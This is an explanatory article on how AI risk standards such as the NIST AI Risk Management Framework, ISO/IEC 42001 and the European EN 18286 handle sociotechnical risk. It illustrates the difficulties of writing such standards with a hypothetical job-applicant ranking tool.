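# Sociotechnical approaches to AI risk standards and the difficulties of writing them

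## What AI risk standards are and what "sociotechnical" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk standards are documents that describe how organisations should find, measure and reduce the harm that AI systems can do. Companies use them to organise their own work, customers write them into contracts, and some carry legal weight in the European Union. Standards bodies increasingly take a "sociotechnical" view of risk, in which harm depends on the model (the trained program that turns inputs into outputs) and also on the data, the design of the system around the model, the setting in which people use it, and the conduct of the organisations that build and run it. This view gives a better account of how harm happens than treating risk as a property of the model alone, but it makes standards much harder to write.

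### Standards and the people who write them

A standard sets out agreed requirements or methods so that strangers can do something the same way and check each other's work. The organisations that draft and publish standards include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work worldwide, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which work for Europe. They also include IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Committees of outside experts do most of the drafting. The European Commission describes the committee for the European AI standards as a mix of people from industry, society and academia, who apply through their national standards body.

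A management-system standard applies to an organisation and covers how it sets policy, assigns duties, keeps records and improves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard of this kind for AI. A product standard covers a particular system and the process of making it acceptably safe. A test-method standard describes how to measure something in enough detail that two laboratories working independently get similar results. Anyone reading a certificate needs to know which kind of standard it is based on, because a company with an orderly management system can still sell a bad product, and a precise test method doesn't specify what result is good enough.

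How binding each sentence in a standard is depends on its verb. KAN (2015), a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, set out the verb forms that ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies share. The examples in the table are invented.

| Verb | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement: whoever departs from it cannot claim conformity | The provider shall record every change to the model. |
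| should | A recommendation | The provider should consult the people whom the system affects. |
| may | Permission | The provider may keep these records in electronic form. |
| can | Possibility or capability | A change in the data can reduce accuracy. |

The IEEE style manual, as reproduced in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, bars "must" from requirements, even though it is the natural English word for a duty. The manual reserves "must" for unavoidable situations.

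KAN would keep "should" out of standards and use it only in guidance documents, because users can ignore a recommendation and still comply. Ignoring it carries some risk, since a judge might later decide that they knew of the advice and ought to have followed it. When members of an AI standards committee cannot agree on a demanding "shall", they can settle for "should", and a company can then skip the clause and still claim conformity.

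### How a voluntary document gains legal effect

Standards are voluntary by default, but a contract can make one binding between two firms, and legislation can give one broader legal effect. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws since 1985 have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows this pattern for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for ranking job applicants.

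1. The Commission sends the European bodies a request that names the legal duties in need of a standard. For the AI Act it listed ten areas, among them risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. A committee drafts the text, with an annex that maps its clauses to provisions of the law. Consultants whom the Commission appoints examine the mapping, and the national standards bodies vote.
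3. The Commission reviews the published standard. If it finds that the text reflects the law accurately, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
4. A provider (whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name) can then follow the cited standard and gain a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal duties that the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

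The presumption shifts the burden of proof but doesn't remove the duty. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that providers value it so highly for AI because the Act mostly prescribes outcomes and processes. Without a shared method, each provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would face a different kind of evidence each time. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (*Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024 wording). Where a standard leaves out a duty, the provider has to prove compliance with it some other way.

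*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited its first standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission had asked for a new standard because it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system in the AI Act. Providers have some time to adapt because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for certain systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

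### "Sociotechnical", from coal mines to accidents

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. Eric Trist belonged to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that in 1949, when the industry was newly nationalised, productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Small teams had once dug the coal by hand and run the whole cycle of work themselves. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, large numbers of men worked along one very long face, each with a single task, and supervisors coordinated them, often by coercion.

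Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a Tavistock fellowship, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found groups of men on a new seam who swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with little supervision. Absence and accidents were low, and output was high. The men told the researchers that they had revived the practices of the hand-working days, now with more machinery. Trist and Bamforth published their study of the longwall method in 1951. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* summarises it as an account of how mechanisation broke up the social structure of the workers it should have benefited. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, who later studied pits in north-west Durham, trace the socio-technical approach to that article.

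Trist concluded that the machinery allowed more than one way of organising the work. The colliery could have carried the usual arrangement into the new seam with minor changes, but it chose a different one, and the results depended on how well the people and the equipment fitted together. This is field observation, not an experiment. Better roof control had made a shorter face possible in the new seam, so the engineering changed along with the organisation, and nobody can say how much each contributed. That weakens the evidence, but it also illustrates the sociotechnical idea that the two are hard to separate.

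The Tavistock researchers wanted higher output and more satisfying work, but engineers took up the same idea to prevent accidents. Their field, system safety, starts from the premise that harm can arise from the way parts interact, even when no part has broken. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, applies this to AI in The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022). A smoke detector saves lives only where the building also has an evacuation plan and someone to fight the fire. A sensor can register wear in an aircraft engine, but the warning helps only if the maintenance team reads it and acts. If the team doesn't, an inspector who tested the sensor would still find nothing wrong with it. Bisconti and Galisai give a similar example of an AI model that predicts equipment failure. The estimate has little direct effect, and the risk comes from how operators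 interpret it, how maintenance schedules change in response, and how repeated false alarms affect operators' trust.

The word "sociotechnical" has come to be used loosely in AI policy. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf found official documents that leave it undefined or apply it to any interaction between technology and society, and they suspect that some technologists use it to dismiss problems they don't want to be responsible for. In its more exact and useful sense, a sociotechnical account treats people, organisations and technology as one system whose behaviour depends on all of them. For Chen and Metcalf, this means that developers remain responsible after deployment, and that deployers and regulators are responsible too. A standards committee therefore has to decide who must carry out each "shall" it writes.

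### A hiring tool

A hypothetical employer receives 50,000 job applications a year. It buys an AI tool to rank them, and its recruiters read the 10,000 ranked highest, so nobody reads the other 40,000. The company that developed and sells the tool is the *provider*. The employer is the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority in the course of their work. Applicants can be harmed even if the provider trains the model once and never alters it, and the model runs exactly as its engineers intended.

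**Data.** Kroll describes a tool that uses past records to rank job applicants by how likely they are to stay and be promoted. If managers have promoted fewer women, the tool will rank women lower, although they are no less qualified. The ranking may even be an accurate prediction. Kroll objects that the obvious fix, raising the women's scores, doesn't address the cause, which is that the organisation does not promote women and wouldn't even without AI.

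The provider also designs what recruiters see. If the screen shows a numbered list without showing how close the scores are, recruiters read applicant 10,000's application but not applicant 10,001's, even though the difference between their scores may not be meaningful.

**Setting.** A provider builds the tool for graduate office jobs, and the employer starts using it to fill warehouse jobs too. Good applicants for warehouse jobs seldom list the degrees and job titles that earn a high score, so the tool ranks them low.

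**Habits.** In the first months, the recruiters open a sample of low-ranked applications each week to see what the tool has passed over. Then they get busy and stop. The ranking is no worse than before, but nobody would now notice an error in it. At first it only set the order in which applications were read, but now the low-ranked ones are rejected unread.

Trist also described a level above the single organisation, that of an industry or a whole society. The hiring tool has effects at this level too. If many employers buy the same product, all of them may leave a low-ranked applicant's application unread, and none could discover this from its own records alone.

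### What a standard has to be, and what the risk is like

A standard must be general, stable and checkable. Sociotechnical risk is particular, it changes, and part of it is a matter of judgement.

AI risk standards have to be general because committees write them for thousands of organisations that they will never see. Whether an employer using a screening tool can reasonably read only a fifth of job applications depends on the job, the number of vacancies and how often the tool is wrong. Bisconti and Galisai conclude that a *horizontal standard*, one for AI in every sector, cannot set performance thresholds that make sense everywhere. For example, a miss rate that people accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

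The publishing rules are designed to keep standards stable. Slides from the Japanese standards organisations JISC/JSA (2026) on the 2026 ISO/IEC procedures show that each document has a stability date. Before that date, a review must recommend whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. But the recruiters in the example changed their habits within months, providers retrain their models, and the pool of job applicants changes from year to year.

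Opinions differ on whether conformity to these standards can be checked. To verify a claim of conformity, an auditor needs objective evidence from observation, measurement or tests, and a second auditor who applies the same method should reach a consistent result. Kroll doubts that safety or trustworthiness can be verified this way, because they are assessments of how a system performs in general. Software security has the same problem, since a working attack proves that a program has a weakness but no test can prove that it has none. Writing about the draft frameworks in 2022, he argued that separate requirements, on their own, break risk into pieces and "create the illusion of control". He thinks an organisation needs a lasting programme of staff, training and oversight.

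Bisconti and Galisai accept most of the difficulty but still think standards are necessary, because a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks and checks. They want horizontal standards to supply the methods and sector standards to supply the thresholds. Their position is closer to Kroll's than it sounds, since a committee can write a requirement for the kind of programme that Kroll wants, and an auditor can inspect its records. Those records are limited evidence, however. A log can prove that recruiters opened forty low-ranked applications in March, but the auditor would have to judge whether they read them fairly and whether forty was enough.

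## Where standards locate the sources of AI risk

The harm in the hiring example came from old promotion records, a screen design, a change of use and a habit that lapsed. Few organisations will look in all those places unless told to, and NIST tried to tell them in its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, after workshops and several public drafts, according to the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is free to read and voluntary. It describes results that organisations should aim for and contains no "shall" requirements.

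### People, harms and stages in the NIST framework

NIST, in the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023), calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" and says that society and human behaviour influence them. It also makes the stronger claim that risks and benefits can emerge from the interplay between the technology and how people use it, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with, and the society around it, so the same model can be harmless in one workplace and dangerous in another.

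NIST sorts harm by who or what suffers it. People can suffer as individuals, as members of a group, or as a society, for instance if fewer of them can take part in democracy. Organisations can lose money, data or reputation. Ecosystems can also be harmed, and NIST counts supply chains and the global financial system among them, as well as the natural environment. Without this list, an employer would probably measure only its own losses from a bad ranking of job applicants and overlook the harm to the applicants.

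NIST adapted the framework's life-cycle model from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The model starts with planning and design, then covers collecting data, building the model, checking it, putting it to use, and operating and monitoring it. NIST lists the people involved in each stage and includes people the system affects, who may have no contract with anyone who built or bought it. Testing is part of every stage. In the hiring example, a provider that tested only before the sale would have missed the switch to warehouse jobs, which happened after deployment.

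The practical part of the framework has four functions. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

| Function | What NIST asks for | What it could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy, make clear who is responsible for which risk, train staff, and plan for faults in software and data from outside suppliers | The employer names a manager who answers for the tool and has the power to suspend it. |
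| Map | Describe the purpose, the setting, the users and the people affected, along with the limits of what the system can do | The provider records that it built the tool for graduate office jobs. |
| Measure | Choose methods, test the system before and during use, and write down which risks nobody can measure | Recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications and count the good ones. |
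| Manage | Rank the risks, decide whether to go ahead, treat the most serious risks first, and respond when something goes wrong | The employer stops using the tool for warehouse jobs. |

In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Govern function applies to the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. Measure is hard to carry out because results change with the setting. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two employers could work through all four functions with the same tool and reach opposite decisions.

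### Kinds of bias and sources of risk

NIST had already applied this way of thinking to bias. In Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds. *Systemic bias* comes from how institutions work and can favour some groups even when nobody in the institution is prejudiced. *Statistical and computational bias* arises when data or calculations misrepresent the people they should describe, for instance when a sample leaves some out. *Human bias* covers systematic errors of judgement, such as trusting an answer because a computer produced it. Schwartz and colleagues think most work on AI bias addresses the statistical kind and neglects the other two.

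A single failure can have systemic, statistical and human sources. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American healthcare organisations used to select high-risk patients for additional care. The developers used the cost of each patient's past care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The inequality is systemic, the choice of cost as a measure is statistical, and the belief that cost was a good enough guide to illness was a human error. The developers missed the problem even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias, and testing how well the model predicted costs wouldn't have revealed it.

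ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, dates from February 2023, a month after NIST's framework, according to a timeline that Schlenoff presented in a keynote for the American National Standards Institute. ISO sells the text, but the contents list is public, and the annex on risk sources has headings for seven of them:

- complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
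- level of automation
- machine learning
- system hardware
- the system life cycle
- technology readiness, meaning how mature the technology is

Judging by its headings alone, this list is more technical than NIST's. The headings on the environment and the level of automation concern the setting, but no heading names an organisation's incentives or inequality in the society that the data describe. The clauses under the headings may cover some of this. ISO and IEC also address organisations' conduct in a separate management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which may explain part of the difference.

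### Why researchers want the whole system assessed

Much of the academic case goes back to *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) by Selbst, boyd and colleagues. Computer scientists use abstraction to make problems manageable, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness depends on those surroundings. They describe five errors, or "traps", all of which could apply to the hiring tool.

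Engineers fall into the *framing* trap if they test whether the ranking is fair but leave out the recruiters who act on it. The *portability* trap is moving the tool from office jobs to warehouse jobs without checking that it still works. The *formalism* trap is assuming that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness, including whether an applicant can contest a decision. A provider falls into the *ripple effect* trap if it doesn't anticipate that installing the tool will change how recruiters behave. *Solutionism* is assuming that the answer must be a technology, when the employer's real problem may be that its managers don't promote women. These are conceptual arguments, and Selbst and colleagues didn't measure how often each error occurs or how much harm it does.

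Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connected the argument to the field of system safety, especially the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system.

Kroll and colleagues develop this at length. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for models that sort cases into two groups. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If the hiring tool had an AUC of 0.9, a good applicant would outrank a poor one in nine pairs out of ten. The score would not measure how many applications the employer's recruiters read, or whether anyone checks the rest.

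System safety offers a method for examining those things. The analyst first names the *losses*, the outcomes that must not happen, and then looks for *hazards*, the system states that could lead to a loss. The best remedy is to redesign the system so that it cannot enter the hazardous state, and the next best is a control that returns it to normal. For the hiring tool, one loss is that a good applicant is rejected unread, and the hazard is that nobody looks at applications below the cut-off. A memo reminding recruiters to sample them is a weak control. The provider could instead mix a few low-ranked applications into every recruiter's list, so that nobody has to remember to check. Kroll and colleagues trace this kind of remedy to factory safety, where a 1915 text recommended machines that would not proceed until the operator had performed the safety step.

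They also criticise the common practice of estimating risk by multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components. Suppose a medical chatbot's filter lets through one dangerous recommendation in 100, and a nurse who checks the output misses one in 100 of those. Multiplying gives one in 10,000, but this assumes the nurse stays just as alert whatever the filter does. A nurse who has seen months of good answers may stop checking carefully, which would move the true figure towards one in 100. Research on automation gives some reason to expect this, since people who supervise a machine without controlling it tend to become complacent.

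*Unsafe at any AUC* takes most of its evidence from disasters outside AI. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some engineers repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather, but they were overruled under pressure at NASA and its contractor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance": people come to accept a fault as normal because it hasn't yet caused visible harm. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX needed little further proof because it had worked in a military tanker. The two aircraft differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found in a stress test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses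 on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, where developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, safety reviewers lack the power to stop a release, and companies sideline research on harms or send it through their lawyers.

The disasters are good evidence that organisations can cause harm in these ways, but poor evidence of how often it happens, because Kroll and colleagues picked cases that ended badly, and nobody has counted the companies that rush their work and never have an accident. Some of the cases are also less clear than they appear in the paper. Kroll and colleagues connect the loss of the submarine USS *Scorpion* with a shortened overhaul, but the US Navy never established why it sank. They also write that investigators of the Chernobyl accident found no operator deviation from procedure. The 1992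 report INSAG-7, by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, but also found that the operators had put the reactor into a state that their procedures did not cover.

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI", including extinction risk, as a distraction from systems already in use. Their argument doesn't support this rejection. Some hazards, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, are present in almost every setting where the model is used, which is the main reason for evaluating general-purpose models directly. A system-safety analyst could treat such an ability as another factor contributing to a loss.

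These lessons are also hard to turn into clauses. Kroll and colleagues warn that a safety culture cannot be installed like an operating system. For example, a standard could require companies to appoint an official critic to question each safety claim, but experiments on team discussion have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a formality. A company could also comply by appointing someone with no access to information and no influence over the release.

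### Does a standard that counts every cause make anyone responsible?

Kroll and colleagues define an AI system to include data, software, procurement, workplace culture and "political-economic forces". If a committee took this definition literally, there would be no limit to what its standard had to cover. Women at the hypothetical employer get fewer promotions partly because of its managers, but perhaps also because of childcare costs, schooling and employment law. A hiring software company can't control these causes, and an auditor couldn't check whether it had tried to.

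Recognising more causes in a standard also makes it easier for each party to shift responsibility to others. The provider can blame the recruiters for not checking the low-ranked applications, the employer can blame the ranking, and both can blame society. Kroll and colleagues call this danger the "problem of many hands". A critic could reasonably prefer a narrow standard that covers only the model and puts a clear duty on one company, even if it misses many of the causes.

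In system safety, the analyst addresses the boundary problem by starting from a defined loss and including only the parts of the surrounding organisation needed to trace the paths to it. Childcare costs may help explain the employer's promotion records, but an analyst can find and control the hazard in the hiring tool without studying those costs. Part of the argument then shifts to which losses to include, but a committee can agree on a list of losses, while it could never finish listing causes.

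The answer on responsibility is to divide duties according to what each actor controls. For the hiring tool, a committee might divide them like this:

| Source of harm | Who can change it | A duty that a standard could set |
|---|---|---|
| Training records in which men got more promotions | Provider | Compare rankings for men and women, and give the results to the employer |
| A screen that hides how close the scores are | Provider | Show when a difference in score is too small to matter |
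| Use for warehouse jobs | Deployer | Check the provider's stated uses before applying the tool to a new kind of job |
| Recruiters who no longer read low-ranked applications | Deployer | Keep reading a sample, and report errors to the provider |
| Many employers rejecting the same people | No single employer | None that an employer could meet alone |

Dividing duties this way lets a standard explain the cause of a harm without making the provider responsible for removing it. The provider has to look for the effects of unequal promotion, but it doesn't have to end unequal promotion. The EU AI Act already gives providers and deployers different duties. *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, contains more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, each labelled with who should carry it out. This shows that measures can be sorted by actor, but not that the companies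 concerned would accept the result.

In practice the division is unfinished. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 on incidents in which AI systems cause harm or come under attack, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the work still to do. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.)

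Dividing duties by control can also go wrong when people formally have control but cannot exercise it in practice. In 2018 an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a person with a bicycle, and the car struck and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues apply Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to people in this position, who absorb the blame for a wider system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. A standard that makes "the human overseer" responsible could put overseers in the same position. To prevent this, a committee would have to attach conditions to the duty, such as enough time to check, the information needed to judge, and the authority to stop the system.

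Harm can also result from a gap between two parties' duties, even when both parties have met them. Elish argues that this happened when Air France flight 447 crashed. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, and no certification covered the interaction between the autopilot and the pilots, so the pilots got the blame. A standard for the hiring tool would therefore need at least one shared duty, such as requiring the provider and the employer to test the ranking jointly with the recruiters who will use it.

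The objection applies to a standard that tries to govern every social cause, but it doesn't justify limiting standards to the model. The last row of the table is its strongest remaining example. If many employers reject the same people, a regulator or an industry body might see the pattern, but applying a standard written for single organisations probably wouldn't reveal it.

### The revision of the NIST framework

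Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed the agency to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Slides from March 2026 still list this among the agency's tasks (NIST, 2026).

The revision could leave the central claim intact, since NIST can call AI systems sociotechnical without mentioning any of those subjects, but it would lose some of the detail. One part of Govern asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risk. The reason is partly practical, because a more varied team may notice harms that a uniform one would miss. Kroll and colleagues also include diverse teams among the themes of their work on safety culture. NIST could keep the practical point by asking for people with knowledge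 of the setting and of those affected. If it deletes the passage without replacing it, organisations will have one less prompt to look for systemic bias.

The effect also depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction, which does not mention managing harmful bias, one of the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI. A narrow reading would remove a few phrases, but a broad one could also remove the passages on inequitable outcomes and environmental harm, leaving organisations with a shorter list of harms to look for.

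The name of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may also change. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. NIST is updating its communications to match, although its website still used the framework's existing name the day after the order. Changing the term wouldn't alter where the framework locates risk, but it could make the text harder to use alongside international standards, because NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from an ISO/IEC vocabulary that uses the older term.

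The best recent sign of NIST's direction is its plan for a *profile*, a version of the framework for one area of use, covering critical infrastructure such as power and water. In *Concept Note*, which NIST published on 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) keep the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI. They also want the profile to account for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and to help operators tell their suppliers what they need, which would support a division of duties. But most of the note is about how machines behave: predictable outputs, resistance to attack, and safe failure. It gives eight examples of AI systems with features that make them more trustworthy. Only two mention a human role, in both cases as a supervisor, and none mentions the communities that depend on the power or water.

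## Standards for how an organisation manages AI

The NIST framework contains no requirements, so an organisation cannot fail it. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers many of the same topics but states requirements using "shall", so an outside auditor can check a company against it and issue a certificate. It applies to organisations that provide or use AI systems, so both the provider of the hiring tool and the employer could apply for certification. ISO and IEC sell the full text, but the standard shares its basic structure with ISO's other management-system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality, and ISO publishes the common wording for free.

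### From scope to certificate

The provider of the hiring tool would go through these steps:

1. Set the scope. The provider decides which AI systems and which parts of the business to include, after considering what customers, regulators and other interested parties need. It could include the hiring tool and leave out a chatbot that it also sells.
2. Adopt a policy. Top management approves a written AI policy, sets objectives and assigns responsibilities.
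3. Assess the risks. The provider decides in advance which risks it will accept. It then lists what could go wrong, and estimates how likely each event is and what the consequences would be for the company, for individuals and for society.
4. Choose controls. A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as a test before each release. Annex A lists 38 of them, on subjects that include data, suppliers and information for users. The provider works out which controls its own risks call for, then goes through Annex A to see whether it has missed any.
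5. Write a statement of applicability. This document lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. An employer that buys a finished tool could reasonably exclude those on acquiring training data.
6. Carry out internal audits. At planned intervals, impartial auditors check whether staff follow the system and whether it works.
7. Hold a management review. Top management goes through the audit findings, the failures and any changes in circumstances, and decides what to improve.
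8. Apply for certification, which is optional. ISO does not certify anyone. A separate certification body reads the documents, then checks whether practice matches them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies themselves.

Two certified companies can have quite different controls, and neither has to publish its statement of applicability. A customer who wants to know how much assurance a certificate provides should ask for that statement and the certificate's scope.

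### What a certificate shows about one AI system

A certificate means that an auditor looked at a sample of records, interviewed some staff, and concluded that the organisation had the required processes and followed them. This conclusion applies only to the scope stated on the certificate. If the organisation left its chatbot out of that scope, the certificate is not evidence of how it manages the chatbot.

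Even for a system within the scope, an audit gives only indirect evidence about the system. The auditor would check that the provider had a process for testing the ranking of job applicants, and would probably read some of the test reports, but would not have to test the ranking. ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no limit on how many good applicants the ranking may miss. An audit of the provider would not cover the recruiters, because they work for the employer.

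Certification can still be useful to a buyer, because a certified provider should be able to say who approved the last change to the model and what happened to the last complaint. A provider that can't answer those questions is unlikely to notice when its product starts to fail.

### Impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect people and society, but leaves the method largely open. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, offers one as guidance, so organisations cannot claim certification to it. Judging by its contents list, it has two main parts. The first covers when to assess, who is responsible, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review, and who approves the result. The second covers what to write down, including the system's purpose, its data and model, the setting, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and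 foreseeable misuse.

A company's ordinary risk assessment tends to start from the company's goals. An impact assessment's main addition is to start from the people affected, which for the hiring tool would be the applicants, including those recruiters never read about. If the provider had asked which other jobs a customer might use the tool for, it might have thought of warehouse work before the employer did.

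ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to take the results of its impact assessment into account in its risk assessment, but the company also writes the criteria for accepting a risk. It could record a serious effect on applicants, judge it acceptable, and still conform to the standard.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are usually those of the organisation doing the assessment, and the effect can be good or bad. In product-safety law, by contrast, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people, whatever the company's objectives.

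Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 unread applications each year come from people the employer would have wanted to interview. The 10,000 applications that recruiters read contain more than enough good candidates for the 500 vacancies. Many companies score a risk's likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The scores in the table are invented but plausible.

| | Risk to the employer's objectives | Risk of harm to people |
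|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5: it happens every year | 5: it happens every year |
| Consequence | 1: the employer still fills every vacancy | 4: about 2,000 capable people lose the chance of an interview |
| Score out of 25 | 5 | 20 |

Both columns describe the same event. Based on the score in the first column, the employer would probably do nothing. It might even count the tool as a success, since under the ISO 31000 definition the recruiters' saved time is a favourable effect on its objectives. That saved time does not reduce the score in the second column.

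The threat of a lawsuit would bring the two scores closer together only if applicants could find out what happened. Someone whose application a recruiter never opened is unlikely to know that the tool was the reason.

The contrast is smaller in practice than in the definitions. An employer can make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists fairness and safety as possible objectives. The standard also requires companies to consider consequences for individuals. The main difference is that a company using ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own objectives and the level of risk it will accept, whereas in product-safety law the legislature has already decided which interests the company must protect.

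### Why the Commission turned ISO/IEC 42001 down

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It must cover, among other things, a strategy for complying with the law, design and testing procedures, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been the quickest way to support this article, since it was already written and companies were using it.

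The European Commission rejected that option. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, it reported "foundational differences" from the Act in the concept of risk and the overall objective of the management system.

The reply doesn't go through the clauses, so outsiders have to judge the two reasons for themselves. The first is slightly oversimplified, because ISO/IEC 42001 does make companies consider harm to individuals. The second is stronger, because a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 by pursuing its own AI policy competently and its product may still break the law, whereas a system under Article 17 exists to keep the product lawful.

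### EN 18286, the European replacement

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for Article 17. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. The final text is for sale. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is free to read, but the committee has since changed at least some of the wording. For example, the draft's scope included "improvement" of the quality management system, but the published scope omits that word.

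The draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements. ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations, but under the draft an employer's satisfaction with the hiring tool does not affect its quality. The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to each system and choose a way to meet them, which can be a harmonised standard, another standard or its own method. If it uses its own method, it must justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the system meets each requirement.

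Other clauses deal with problems that arose in the hiring example:

- **Testing.** The provider must write test plans with limits for an acceptable result, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests.
- **Monitoring.** The provider must monitor each system until nobody uses it any more, and must draw on feedback from the people affected. If it can't detect faults without the employer's help, it must put monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where these are necessary to reduce risk.
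- **Serious incidents.** The provider must investigate them and report to the authorities within 2 days if critical infrastructure is involved, 10 days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a discriminatory ranking could be one.

The monitoring clause matters because it can affect what the employer must do, even though EN 18286 is for providers and places no requirements on the employer. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use. If the provider's instructions say that recruiters should read a weekly sample of low-ranked applications, this review is no longer optional for the employer.

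The draft is weaker on consulting people. Its example of an AI system for recruiting or managing workers describes consulting them and their representatives as "essential", but the clause it illustrates recommends only that the provider "should consider" consultation.

The European draft also provides less for staff who want to raise concerns than ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a process for reporting concerns among its Annex A controls, so a company that leaves it out has to give a reason. In the European draft, the provider "can" set one up, which is weaker than a recommendation.

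| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286, October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that provide or use AI | Providers |
| Aim | Responsible management of AI in line with the organisation's policy and objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Main concept of risk | Effect of uncertainty | Probability and severity of harm |
| Choice of controls | The organisation chooses, and explains what it leaves out | The provider must meet every applicable legal requirement, but can choose how |
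| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, after citation and within limits |

CEN-CENELEC adapted the draft's clauses on leadership, policy, objectives and corrective action from ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse some of its work. An annex matches the clause headings of the two documents and lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the draft's compliance strategy or its chapter on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents. The gap is smaller than the headings suggest, though, because Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers and monitoring.

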